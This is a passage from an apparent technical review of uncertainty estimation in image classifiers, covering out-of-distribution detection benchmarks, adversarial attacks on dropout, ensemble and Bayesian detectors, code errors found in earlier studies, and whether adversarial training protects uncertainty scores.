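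The theory predicts that the maximum averaged probability is best for catching errors, but only if the probabilities are accurate. For the deep ensemble on ImageNet, the maximum averaged probability was the worst of three total scores, with an average error of 6.8%, against 6.6% for predictive entropy and 6.5% for the total score from the Brier loss. For most methods on CIFAR-10, the three scores gave nearly the same results.

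In some experiments, mutual information is worse than total uncertainty at catching errors. Hofman and colleagues trained random forests (ensembles of decision trees) to predict the type of forest cover on a piece of land. The average error was 20.4% when they used maximum probability to decide which inputs to reject, 23.4% with predictive entropy and 27.6% with mutual information. An engineer who chose mutual information for its results on OOD images would therefore get more errors on familiar data.

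The rankings of whole methods also change between datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked every combination of method and score on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. For OOD detection, the rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.37, and it was 0.5 or less for nine of their thirteen performance measures. In *probly*, DDU beat a single network on near-OOD images by 0.027 for CIFAR-10 but lost to it by 0.096 for ImageNet.

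The training set also affects whether uncertainty remains useful under a shift. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that uncertainty predicted errors almost equally well at every level of image corruption, even when accuracy had dropped below 25%. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty predicted errors less well as accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the results differ because ImageNet contains a much wider range of photographs, but they didn't test this.

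Differences in training can matter more than the choice between two good scores. Hofman and colleagues (2025) and the newer *probly* benchmark used the same ResNet-18 code for CIFAR-10. With deep ensembles scored by mutual information and house numbers as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.872 in the 2025 paper and 0.948 in *probly*. The 2025 networks trained for 100 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001, and the *probly* networks for 200 passes at 0.1. The gap of 0.076 is far larger than mutual information's lead over class variance on this pair of datasets, which was at most 0.010 in either study. A comparison of AUROCs from different papers is therefore weak evidence of which score is better, unless the papers share a training procedure.

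### Properties that change together

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a million training images, while CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 50,000 training images. The researchers also used larger images, different networks and pretrained weights for ImageNet. The difference in the number of classes could plausibly explain why class variance falls from 0.830 to 0.580 between the two datasets, but the comparison can't rule out the other differences as causes.

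None of these benchmarks relates detection to the intrinsic dimension of the images, so they cannot test the predictions of Penrod and colleagues. Ambiguity has received more attention, and Mucsányi and colleagues measured it directly from human labels. However, they did so only for photographs from the training distribution, and their OOD images were damaged copies of those photographs. A benchmark could hold ambiguity fixed by comparing in-distribution and OOD images on which people disagree equally often. It could also estimate the intrinsic dimension of each OOD set with several estimators and check whether dimension predicts the best score better than the labels "near" and "far" do.

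Hofman and colleagues also argue that the AUROC depends on the type of shift as well as on the score, because a new object, a change of weather and a synthetic distortion separate from the training data in different ways. They warn against treating their own result for mutual information as universal.

Some detectors are also fitted using examples of the kind of shift they will be tested on. The Mahalanobis method combines its distances from different layers with a logistic regression, which needs examples of both ordinary and OOD images. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the OOD examples were photographs at the second level of damage, and the method ranked first when tested at that level. At the third level, deep ensembles and a type of ensemble that needs less compute overtook it. At the fourth and fifth levels, it did worse than a single ordinary network, although almost every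 other method detected the images more easily as the damage became more severe.

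## Experiments with attacks on the predicted label

Attacked images are a harder test of the metrics than the photographs in OOD benchmarks. The most common attacks are designed only to change the predicted label, but even these can give an attacked image a lower uncertainty score than an ordinary one.

### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image x in a single step:

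x* = x + ε · sign(∇J),

where ∇J is the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the loss for the correct label, and ε is the strength of the attack. Every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change of at most ε per pixel would raise it more. Real losses curve, so the best direction at the start of the step may be a poor one by the end.

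Iterative attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) both work this way. The momentum iterative method (MIM) also carries part of each step's direction over to the next.

Another kind of attack looks for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, use an attack of their own that minimises

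‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, −κ ),

where Z_i is the raw score of class i, t is the wrong class the attacker wants, and c balances the two terms. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling as soon as the classifier chooses t. A larger κ rewards the attacker for pushing the score of t further ahead, which produces a confident error.

A BNN or a dropout network averages many predictions, so the attacker should raise the loss of the average. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) shows that the gradient of this loss is an average of the individual models' gradients, weighted by the probability each model gives the correct class. Weighting all the gradients equally is a different and usually weaker attack. Suppose there are two classes, and one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 while another gives it 0.9.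 The gradients of their losses with respect to the raw scores have sizes 0.999 and 0.1. In an equal average, the first model contributes 91% of the total, although the attack has already fooled it. The proper weights reduce its share to about 1%.

A detector also has to work against attackers who know about it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know the detector exists. The second knows its design and all its parameters. The third knows only the design, so they train a substitute and attack that, hoping the attack also works on the original. Success against the first attacker is weak evidence of security, because it may last only until someone learns how the detector works. Testing against the other two requires an adaptive attack.

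### Why entropy rises and then falls

Suppose two models classify an image into one of two classes. After an attack moves the image a distance t, the raw score for the correct class minus the score for the other class is 3 − 2t in the first model and 3 − t in the second.

| Distance t | Probability of the correct class in each model | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953, 0.953 | 0.191 | 0 |
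| 2 | 0.269, 0.731 | 0.693 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.0001, 0.047 | 0.112 | 0.016 |
| 10 | below 0.0001, 0.0009 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |

An attack that stops at the decision boundary (t = 2) raises both predictive entropy and mutual information. If the attack continues, the model assigns almost all the probability to the wrong class. By t = 6, predictive entropy is lower than it was for the original image. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so its upper bound has also fallen.

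At t = 6, though, mutual information is still higher than at the start, because the two models agreed exactly about the original image. Real networks disagree slightly about ordinary images, so many of those images could easily have a mutual information above 0.0003.

### The early case for detection

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) proposed dropout uncertainty as a detector of adversarial images in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They combined the variance of the predictions across 50 dropout passes with an estimate of how dense the training data are around an image's features. They expected the density estimate to catch images far from the training data of the predicted class, and the variance to catch images near a decision boundary.

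The experiments included two versions of BIM, one that stopped at the first misclassification and one that continued for a fixed number of steps. The saliency-map attack changes pixels two at a time. The table gives the share of images whose variance rose under attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, fixed number of steps | 60.7% | 4.0% |
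| Saliency map | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

When BIM continued past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, the variance did not rise for 96% of the images. Ma and colleagues later found the same reversal.

Feinman and colleagues nevertheless reported overall AUROCs of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on house numbers, using a logistic regression that combined variance and density and was trained on examples of the same attacks. On the CIFAR-10 images from the longer BIM attack, this combined detector reached 0.954, probably because the density fell for 98.8% of them. The overall figures are therefore poor evidence of how well variance works alone.

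Rawat and colleagues tested four approximate BNNs, including MC dropout, on MNIST. Predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of forward passes that disagreed with the majority class all rose as the attack got stronger. But they used only one attack, FGSM, and plotted the results without reporting detection rates. Random noise raised the scores similarly, so a high score could also come from camera noise. Some plots use an attack strength of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

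Physical attacks have given similar results. *APRICOT* (2019) used dropout variance to flag the errors that adversarial patches caused in an object detector, which finds and labels objects in a scene. Variance worked well, and the paper attributes this to many patches failing to produce the class the attacker wanted. Those failures suggest that the errors lay near decision boundaries. The detector's ordinary false alarms complicated the results. Variance might have done worse against patches that reliably produced a confident error.

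### An adaptive attack on dropout variance

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. On MNIST, the dropout detector caught 96% of FGSM and saliency-map examples with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It caught 75% of examples from Carlini and Wagner's own attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack was not adapted to the detector.

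The researchers' first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class that the attacker had to avoid. It failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The variance comes from probabilities, which can change by several orders of magnitude during the attack, so no single value of c worked throughout. If they had stopped there, the detector would have looked fairly robust to adaptive attacks.

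For their second attempt, they fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, which gave them several ordinary networks. They then added up the losses of these networks and looked for an image that all of them assigned to the same wrong class. The loss didn't include the variance, because the variance is already low if every network confidently makes the same error. This attack evaded the detector 98% of the time.

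The detector forced attacks to change images more. On MNIST, the average length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which people still couldn't see. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that length alters each pixel value by 2% of its full range.

An attacker who lacked the network's parameters did almost as well. Images made with a substitute network fooled the target 90% of the time on MNIST, and 98% of the time if the attacker allowed a perturbation with a 15% larger norm. Carlini and Wagner attribute both results to the randomness of dropout. An attacker who doesn't know which units dropout will turn off must find an image that fools many networks, and such an image usually fools other networks too.

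They called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken". Evading the density score of Feinman and colleagues required a slightly larger change on MNIST (3.81), but the score failed on CIFAR-10 even without an adaptive attack. On 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original.

### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal tested whether mutual information could detect attacks on larger photographs where entropy failed. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new layer, and trained it to tell cats from dogs. Each prediction averaged 20 dropout passes. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of ordinary and noisy ones. The table gives AUROCs at strength 5, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The ordinary network has the same weights but uses no dropout at test time.

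| Attack | Entropy, ordinary network | Predictive entropy, MC dropout | Mutual information, MC dropout | Labels changed, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% |
| BIM | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% |
| MIM | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% |

The two iterated attacks were the most successful and produced the lowest predictive entropy, as expected if they pushed images far past the decision boundary. Doubling the attack strength hardly changed the results.

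Flagging low entropy instead of high entropy would raise the AUROC against BIM from 0.071 to 0.929, higher than mutual information's. But this reversed detector would score only 0.574 against the one-step attack, and it would miss any attack that stopped at the boundary. It would also be useless in a system that should answer when it is confident.

Smith and Gal report that BIM changed the label for 90.0% of images with dropout and 75.7% without it. This contradicts their conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. Dropout also reduced accuracy on unattacked photographs in this experiment, which may account for part of the gap.

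### Errors in the code

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind this experiment and found three errors.

The first concerns batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs. At test time it should use fixed values saved from training, but Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode, where it uses the statistics of whichever images are in the same batch. The code processed the ordinary, noisy and attacked photographs separately, so the grouping itself could make the scores differ between groups.

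The second error affected the noisy photographs. Their pixel values covered a range of about 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which destroyed most of the content and made the photographs look almost alike. The network's mutual information on them was very low.

Noisy images in the comparison set could have inflated the AUROC considerably. Suppose half the comparison images were noisy and every attacked photograph scored above all the noisy ones. An overall AUROC of 0.728 would then imply an AUROC of 0.456 against ordinary photographs, which is worse than chance.

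The third error weakened the attack. The network already output probabilities, but the attack software was written for raw scores and applied the softmax again. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.232. The loss can then range only from 1.46 to 2.46 instead of from zero to infinity. Every earlier study whose code Feng and colleagues examined had this error.

After Feng and colleagues fixed the code, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and attacked photographs, and sometimes lowered it. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. A stronger attack, which began by fooling the network with dropout switched off, reduced accuracy to 2%. They didn't recompute the AUROC, so there is no corrected figure to compare with 0.728, but their results remove most of this experiment's support for using mutual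 information to detect attacks.

They also re-ran a defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, which adds a penalty during training to make a BNN more robust. The original code computed the attack's gradient from one randomly chosen model and used far too large a step size. Fixing these errors lowered accuracy on MNIST under a 15-step attack of strength 0.16 from 11.4% to 4.2%, so the defence was even weaker than it had appeared.

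### New tests of Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues then trained their own BNNs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MC dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution over the network's outputs as well as its weights. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was too slow for the ResNet. The attack strengths were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, all common choices in robustness research.

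To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images and rejected those with the highest predictive entropy first. Their summary score is the average accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the attack fools the model every time and the model makes no other errors, random rejection scores 50%.

Feng and colleagues put the best and worst possible scores in that case at 87.5% and 12.5%, which assumes that accuracy changes linearly as images are rejected. But once a perfect detector has rejected a share r of the images, accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r), up to r = 0.5, so the exact limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%. Scores can exceed the upper limit if the model still classifies some attacked images correctly. In the table, "accuracy" means accuracy on attacked images, and all figures are percentages.

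| Data | Model | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, 40-step PGD | Detection score, FGSM | Detection score, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 21.4 | 0.6 | 86.7 | 63.2 |
| MNIST | MC dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 83.3 | 24.6 |
| MNIST | Variational inference | 2.6 | 0.6 | 75.0 | 35.3 |
| MNIST | Function-space inference | 41.9 | 0.6 | 88.5 | 38.8 |
| MNIST | Ordinary network | 37.2 | 1.1 | – | – |
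| Fashion-MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 32.8 | 6.7 | 76.2 | 47.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MC dropout | 18.5 | 5.4 | 75.3 | 31.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational inference | 14.0 | 5.5 | 62.0 | 30.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Function-space inference | 23.9 | 5.5 | 69.6 | 30.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary network | 34.7 | 8.0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 26.5 | 4.2 | 77.0 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational inference | 37.2 | 5.3 | 82.4 | 19.8 |
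| CIFAR-10 | Function-space inference | 43.9 | 5.2 | 85.2 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 24.0 | 4.7 | – | – |

PGD reduced every model's accuracy to below 10%, the level expected from guessing. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network did slightly better than all the BNNs. PGD also made most of the detectors ineffective, although it was designed to change only the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, all the detection scores were close to the minimum, so the models were more certain about nearly every attacked image than about ordinary ones.

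Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST was the exception, as it still detected attacks better than random. Its detection score was 63.2% against PGD, and 60.2% when a second stage of the attack also lowered the uncertainty. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe all the detectors as failing. The network had only 100,000 parameters, and they leave open how larger ones would behave.

The same models also had to detect images from unfamiliar classes, such as clothing for a network trained on digits. Without an attack, the detection scores ranged from 75% to 84%. The researchers then changed the unfamiliar images to lower their predictive entropy, using the same attack strengths. Scores fell to between 15% and 21% for all the approximate methods. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, they fell to 47% on MNIST and 45% on Fashion-MNIST. Adding random noise to the unfamiliar images had almost no effect.

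### The dispute over Bayesian robustness

The theorem that a BNN's gradients cancel on average away from the data manifold suggests that gradient attacks on BNNs should fail. Carbone and colleagues reported that such attacks failed, and Feng and colleagues re-ran their code with a corrected attack. The 2024 version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues contains new experiments with smaller networks. The table compares accuracy on attacked MNIST digits.

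| Model | Study | Strength | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Carbone and colleagues | 0.1 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Bortolussi and colleagues | 0.1 | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Feng and colleagues, re-run | 0.3 | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | Carbone and colleagues | 0.1 | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational inference | Bortolussi and colleagues | 0.1 | 62.3% | 50.8% |
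| Variational inference | Feng and colleagues, re-run | 0.3 | 51.5% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary network | Bortolussi and colleagues | 0.1 | 37.6% | 33.4% |

The figures from 2020 were suspicious even without the code. Carbone and colleagues also moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, which reduced the accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network to 85.0%. Random changes reduced accuracy more than FGSM and PGD did in three of their four comparisons, including this one. They took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished, but it also showed that the networks were not robust, because a model is robust only if no change of the permitted size fools it.

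Feng and colleagues found three causes in the code. The attack averaged the models' gradients equally, it applied the softmax twice, and the raw scores were so large that many gradients rounded to zero. To correct the last problem, they divided the raw scores by 100 while searching for adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the original network.

Their re-run does not isolate the effect of these corrections, because it also raised the attack strength from 0.1 to 0.3. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends testing a defence within the limits where its designers claim it works. By that standard, breaking a BNN at 0.3 doesn't refute a claim about 0.1. Feng and colleagues also tested their own models at smaller strengths and found no clear advantage for BNNs, but accuracy at those strengths varied a lot with the random seed and training settings.

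In the newer experiments by Bortolussi and colleagues, PGD is at least as effective as FGSM, as it should be. Under PGD, the BNN from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still has a large advantage over the ordinary network on MNIST (86.4% against 33.4%) and a smaller one on Fashion-MNIST at strength 0.05 (63.9% against 41.0%). But the attack formula in the paper still gives the gradients equal weight when averaging them. PGD also took only 15 steps, whereas *Obfuscated Gradients* used between 100 and 10,000, as many as each attack needed to converge.

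Bortolussi and colleagues also used a gradient-free attack called ZOO. It changes the input slightly, queries the BNN, and estimates the gradient from the differences between the outputs. Because it queries the averaged prediction, it avoids the mistake of averaging the gradients equally. They report that BNNs resisted it much better than ordinary networks, and that BNNs trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo resisted it better than those trained with variational inference.

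The ZOO results are the researchers' best evidence that the robustness is real, but they have limits. The plots show how much the predicted probabilities changed, not accuracy under attack. The researchers also chose a different strength for each training method, so the plots don't compare the methods at a single strength. And if large raw scores make the probabilities round to exactly 0 or 1, small changes to the input don't change them, and ZOO may fail for the same reason as a gradient attack.

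Feng and colleagues accept the theorem. The remaining dispute is about finite networks at small attack strengths, especially networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. An experiment could settle it by attacking the networks from the 2024 paper at strength 0.1, using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, rescaled raw scores, and enough steps that adding more makes no difference.

### Whether uncertainty goes with robustness

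High uncertainty on attacked images is not a reliable sign of robustness on any of these datasets, though the reasons differ.

Feng and colleagues trained four BNNs on MNIST. Under PGD, all four had accuracies of 0.5% to 0.6%, but their detection scores ranged from 24.6% to 63.2%. The higher uncertainty of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network helped to detect attacks but didn't prevent errors. Under FGSM, the more robust models also had higher detection scores, partly because the score counts attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. With random rejection, function-space inference would have scored about 20 points more than ordinary variational inference, but the actual gap was 14 points.

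Among the BNNs on Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the highest accuracy under PGD and the best detection score, though that score was slightly below chance. The ordinary network was more accurate under PGD than any of the BNNs.

Under PGD on CIFAR-10, detection score and accuracy were not positively related. MC dropout had the highest detection score and the lowest accuracy, although all the differences were small and every detector did far worse than chance. Carlini and Wagner needed a change five times as large to evade the classifier and detector together, which is better evidence that dropout uncertainty can add some protection on this dataset. Because that result covers both, it doesn't show that the classifier itself is more robust.

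In the cats-and-dogs experiment, low entropy went with low robustness. Dropout made the network easier to fool with BIM and reduced the AUROC of entropy from 0.322 to 0.071. An engineer who saw only the dropout network's confidence on the attacked photographs would have misjudged its robustness.

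## Experiments with attacks on the uncertainty score

An attack meant only to cause a wrong label can also lower the uncertainty score. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that such attacks reduced the predictive entropy of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions, on most of 16 datasets. Other attackers target the score itself. They lower it to make a system accept a wrong prediction or an OOD input, or raise it to overwhelm a hospital's doctors with scans that don't need review. These attacks can leave the predicted label unchanged, so a test that measures only accuracy would miss them.

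### Two objectives

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, write both aims as one problem. Given an input x and an uncertainty score U, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

γ · U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε.

Setting γ = 1 gives the lowest uncertainty score the attacker can reach (an overconfidence attack), and γ = −1 gives the highest (an underconfidence attack). The formula doesn't use the true label, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

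The experiments covered only overconfidence attacks, mainly on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. One attack directly minimised the variance of the predictions. Another, the stabilizing attack, raised the average probability of the class the model already favoured, which also reduces disagreement between predictions. For example, if five models give a class an average probability of 0.99, none of them can give it less than 0.95, so all five are confident and agree.

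On MC dropout networks, the stabilizing attack lowered both entropy and variance more than an attack that minimized the variance. Neither attack reduced accuracy. An attack that also had to change the label was less efficient at first, because uncertainty rises as the input approaches the decision boundary.

Deep ensembles were the easiest to manipulate, which surprised Ledda and colleagues. From similar starting levels, attacks at 8/255 cut the variance to about 10⁻⁶ for an ensemble and about 10⁻⁴ for a network trained with dropout. This may be because the attacker optimised each image against the same five networks that later scored it, whereas dropout draws new random networks every time. The researchers suggest that a larger ensemble might resist better, but they didn't test one.

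To test whether the attack changed how inputs were ranked by uncertainty, they also mixed 600 familiar images from CIFAR-10 with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100 and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. As the attack got stronger, the models began to reject the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. DUQ, which measures the distance to the nearest class centre, got worse even with small changes to the images. Larger changes didn't reduce its accuracy to zero, perhaps because some unfamiliar images start too far from any centre for the attack to move them close to one.

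The same paper also reports attacks on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a photograph. Uncertainty is normally high along the edges of objects because the label changes there. An attack that minimised the variance left much of this uncertainty in place. Pushing every pixel towards "background" worked better, lowering both entropy and variance across the whole image. It also erased the object from the predicted map, so a user would see an empty scene with no sign of uncertainty. The paper shows these results on two example photographs and gives no averages over a dataset.

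### Bayesian models

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) let the attacker choose a target distribution π and minimise KL(π ‖ p̄), where p̄ is the model's averaged prediction for the changed input. If π gives all its probability to one class k, the divergence is −log p̄(k). Minimising it is the same as the stabilizing attack when k is the predicted class. If π is uniform over C classes, the attacker minimises −(1/C) Σ_c log p̄(c), up to a constant, which raises the entropy.

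They trained a small variational BNN, with two hidden layers of ten units, on MNIST. The unfamiliar images came from notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J. Without an attack, the letters had higher predictive entropy than the digits. An adversarial change of length 0.5 nearly erased that difference. Spread evenly across an image, a change of that length alters each pixel by about 0.018, if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

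Arce and colleagues then mixed equal numbers of digits and letters and measured accuracy on the images with the lowest entropy. Before the attack, these were mostly digits, and accuracy was high. After the attack, accuracy fell sharply at every entropy threshold. They report the results only as plots, without AUROCs, and their network is far smaller than any in practical use. But Feng and colleagues had already shown that larger networks are vulnerable by making approximate BNNs more certain about unfamiliar classes than familiar ones.

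Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering the entropy of letters, plausibly because the attack only has to move a digit towards a decision boundary, and one is usually nearby in an undefended network. A letter may start close to several boundaries, and the attack has to move it away from all of them.

More training data can limit an attack on epistemic uncertainty, as their experiments with linear regression illustrate. The variance of the prediction at x is

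σ² + xᵀΛ⁻¹x,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the matrix Λ grows with the training set. An attacker can change only the second term. With two independent inputs of variance 1 and σ² = 1, doubling the variance requires an input about 3.3 from the origin if there are ten training points, but about 32 if there are 1,000. A classifier's predictive entropy has no such protection, because decision boundaries remain however much data it has seen.

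### Dirichlet-based models

The problem was known well before these experiments. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four kinds of network that output a Dirichlet distribution. Two were the evidential and posterior networks, which do poorly on ImageNet even without an attack. The others were prior networks, which also train on OOD examples, and distilled ensembles, in which one network imitates several. Their score was the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is high when many different sets of class probabilities are plausible. Their numbers don't carry over directly to predictive entropy, which is a different measure.

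The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection when the attacker adds a perturbation of length up to 0.5 to either the familiar or the unfamiliar images. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Training and OOD images | Model | No attack | Familiar images attacked | OOD images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) | Posterior network | 0.870 | 0.302 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) | Prior network | 0.624 | 0.138 | 0.148 |
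| CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) | Distilled ensemble | 0.870 | 0.293 | 0.262 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) | Evidential network | 0.880 | 0.246 | 0.479 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | Posterior network | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.816 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | Prior network | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | Distilled ensemble | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| MNIST, KMNIST | Evidential network | 0.812 | 0.746 | 0.354 |

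All four detectors fell below chance on CIFAR-10, while two of them hardly changed on MNIST at a perturbation length of 0.5. When the attacker could change the digits by a length of 4, all four AUROCs were below 0.5 on MNIST as well. MNIST alone doesn't explain the resistance at length 0.5, because the small BNN in the experiment by Arce and colleagues failed at that length.

Kopetzki and colleagues also tried adversarial training, with attacks on either the label or the uncertainty score. They then tested the detectors with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and guarantees that the majority classification can't change within some distance of the image. After training on label attacks, and with the strongest noise, the distilled ensemble correctly certified 100% of house numbers as OOD and 0% of CIFAR-10 images as familiar, the same figures as a detector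 that flags every image. For most of the models, greater robustness on one group came with less on the other.

### Why adversarial training raises entropy

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, they argue that adversarial training, which is meant to protect the predicted label, also protects the uncertainty score. Their proof assumes two classes and unlimited data.

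Suppose the true probability of class A is z for a given input, and the network outputs α. Ordinary training minimises −z log α − (1 − z) log(1 − α), and the best output is α = z. Now let an attacker lower the probability of the true class by β, whichever class that is. The loss becomes

−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1).

This output is always closer to 0.5 than z is, so its entropy is higher. For example, with z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the network outputs 0.77, and the entropy is 0.539 instead of 0.199.

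Ledda and colleagues infer that an attacker can reach a narrower range of scores. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an image that the attacker can't push across the boundary can't reach the maximum. An attacker who wants a low entropy has to reduce it by more, because it starts higher.

Neither step guarantees much. In the example, an attacker who can also raise the probability by 0.2 moves it from 0.77 to 0.97. The entropy is then 0.135, which is lower than the ordinary network's entropy on the unattacked image. With ten classes, a network can spread its probability almost evenly without changing its top class, so a stable label doesn't prevent a high uncertainty score.

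The formula also predicts that, for a given input, the extra entropy is greatest where the attacker still has the most power, an implication the paper doesn't draw. The proof treats β as fixed, but an attacker can shift a more robust network's probabilities less, which means a smaller β. As β falls to zero, α returns to z and the extra entropy disappears.

### Results on RobustBench

Ledda and colleagues attacked 15 CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking of models by their accuracy under attack. For each image, they searched for the lowest and highest entropy they could produce by changing each pixel by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 or 4/255 for ImageNet. They call the difference the uncertainty span. The table lists some of the models. "Underconfidence" is accuracy minus average confidence on ordinary images.

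| Dataset | Model | Robust accuracy | Underconfidence | Mean span (nats) | Span as share of maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | C2, ResNet-18 | 52.5% | 0.39 | 0.335 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | C11, Wide ResNet | 71.1% | 0.27 | 0.368 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | C4, Wide ResNet | 66.1% | 0.09 | 0.555 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | C1, ResNet-50 | 49.3% | 0.09 | 0.821 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | C14, Wide ResNet | 63.9% | 0.15 | 0.920 | 40% |
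| ImageNet | I8, ConvNeXt-L | 58.5% | 0.16 | 1.348 | 20% |
| ImageNet | I2, ResNet-18 | 25.3% | 0.11 | 1.850 | 27% |
| ImageNet | I5, Swin-B | 56.2% | 0.19 | 1.934 | 28% |
| ImageNet | I1, ResNet-50 | 29.2% | 0.06 | 2.272 | 33% |

The raw spans are much larger on ImageNet, but so is the maximum entropy, which is 6.91 nats for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 2.30 for CIFAR-10's ten. As shares of the maximum, the spans on the two datasets overlap. One CIFAR-10 model had an even smaller span, 0.149. The researchers mark this result as unreliable because the model's gradients are hard to use and the search may have failed.

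Most of the models were underconfident, as the theory predicts. Across the other 14 CIFAR-10 models, a narrow span correlates more strongly with underconfidence (rank correlation about 0.84) than with robust accuracy (about 0.44). C2, for example, has the narrowest span and the greatest underconfidence of the 14, but the third-lowest robust accuracy. On ImageNet the two correlations are nearly equal, at 0.58 for underconfidence and 0.55 for robust accuracy, but eight models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

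All 23 models are robust ones from the ranking, so the comparison can't show how much adversarial training narrows the span relative to undefended networks. Ledda and colleagues rely instead on their 2023 results, in which undefended models failed completely.

The attack also lowered the entropy of unfamiliar images for six of the CIFAR-10 models. On photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes, the AUROC was between 0.816 and 0.840 before the attack. At 8/255, it fell to 0.348 for C14 and to between 0.642 and 0.676 for the other five models, which is still above chance. On MNIST digits, C14 was the best of the six, and the same attack lowered its AUROC only from 0.943 to 0.914. The robustness of C14's score therefore depends on which unfamiliar images the attacker has.

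Adversarial training may make entropy worse at detecting out-of-distribution images when there is no attack. In tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, which used all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, an ordinary network's entropy reached an AUROC of 0.894. The robust models scored lower even before an attack, as one would expect if adversarial training makes familiar images look uncertain too.

### Entropy without robustness

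Temperature scaling can change a network's predictive entropy without changing its robust accuracy. For example, dividing all of the network's raw scores by ten raises the entropy but changes no predicted label.

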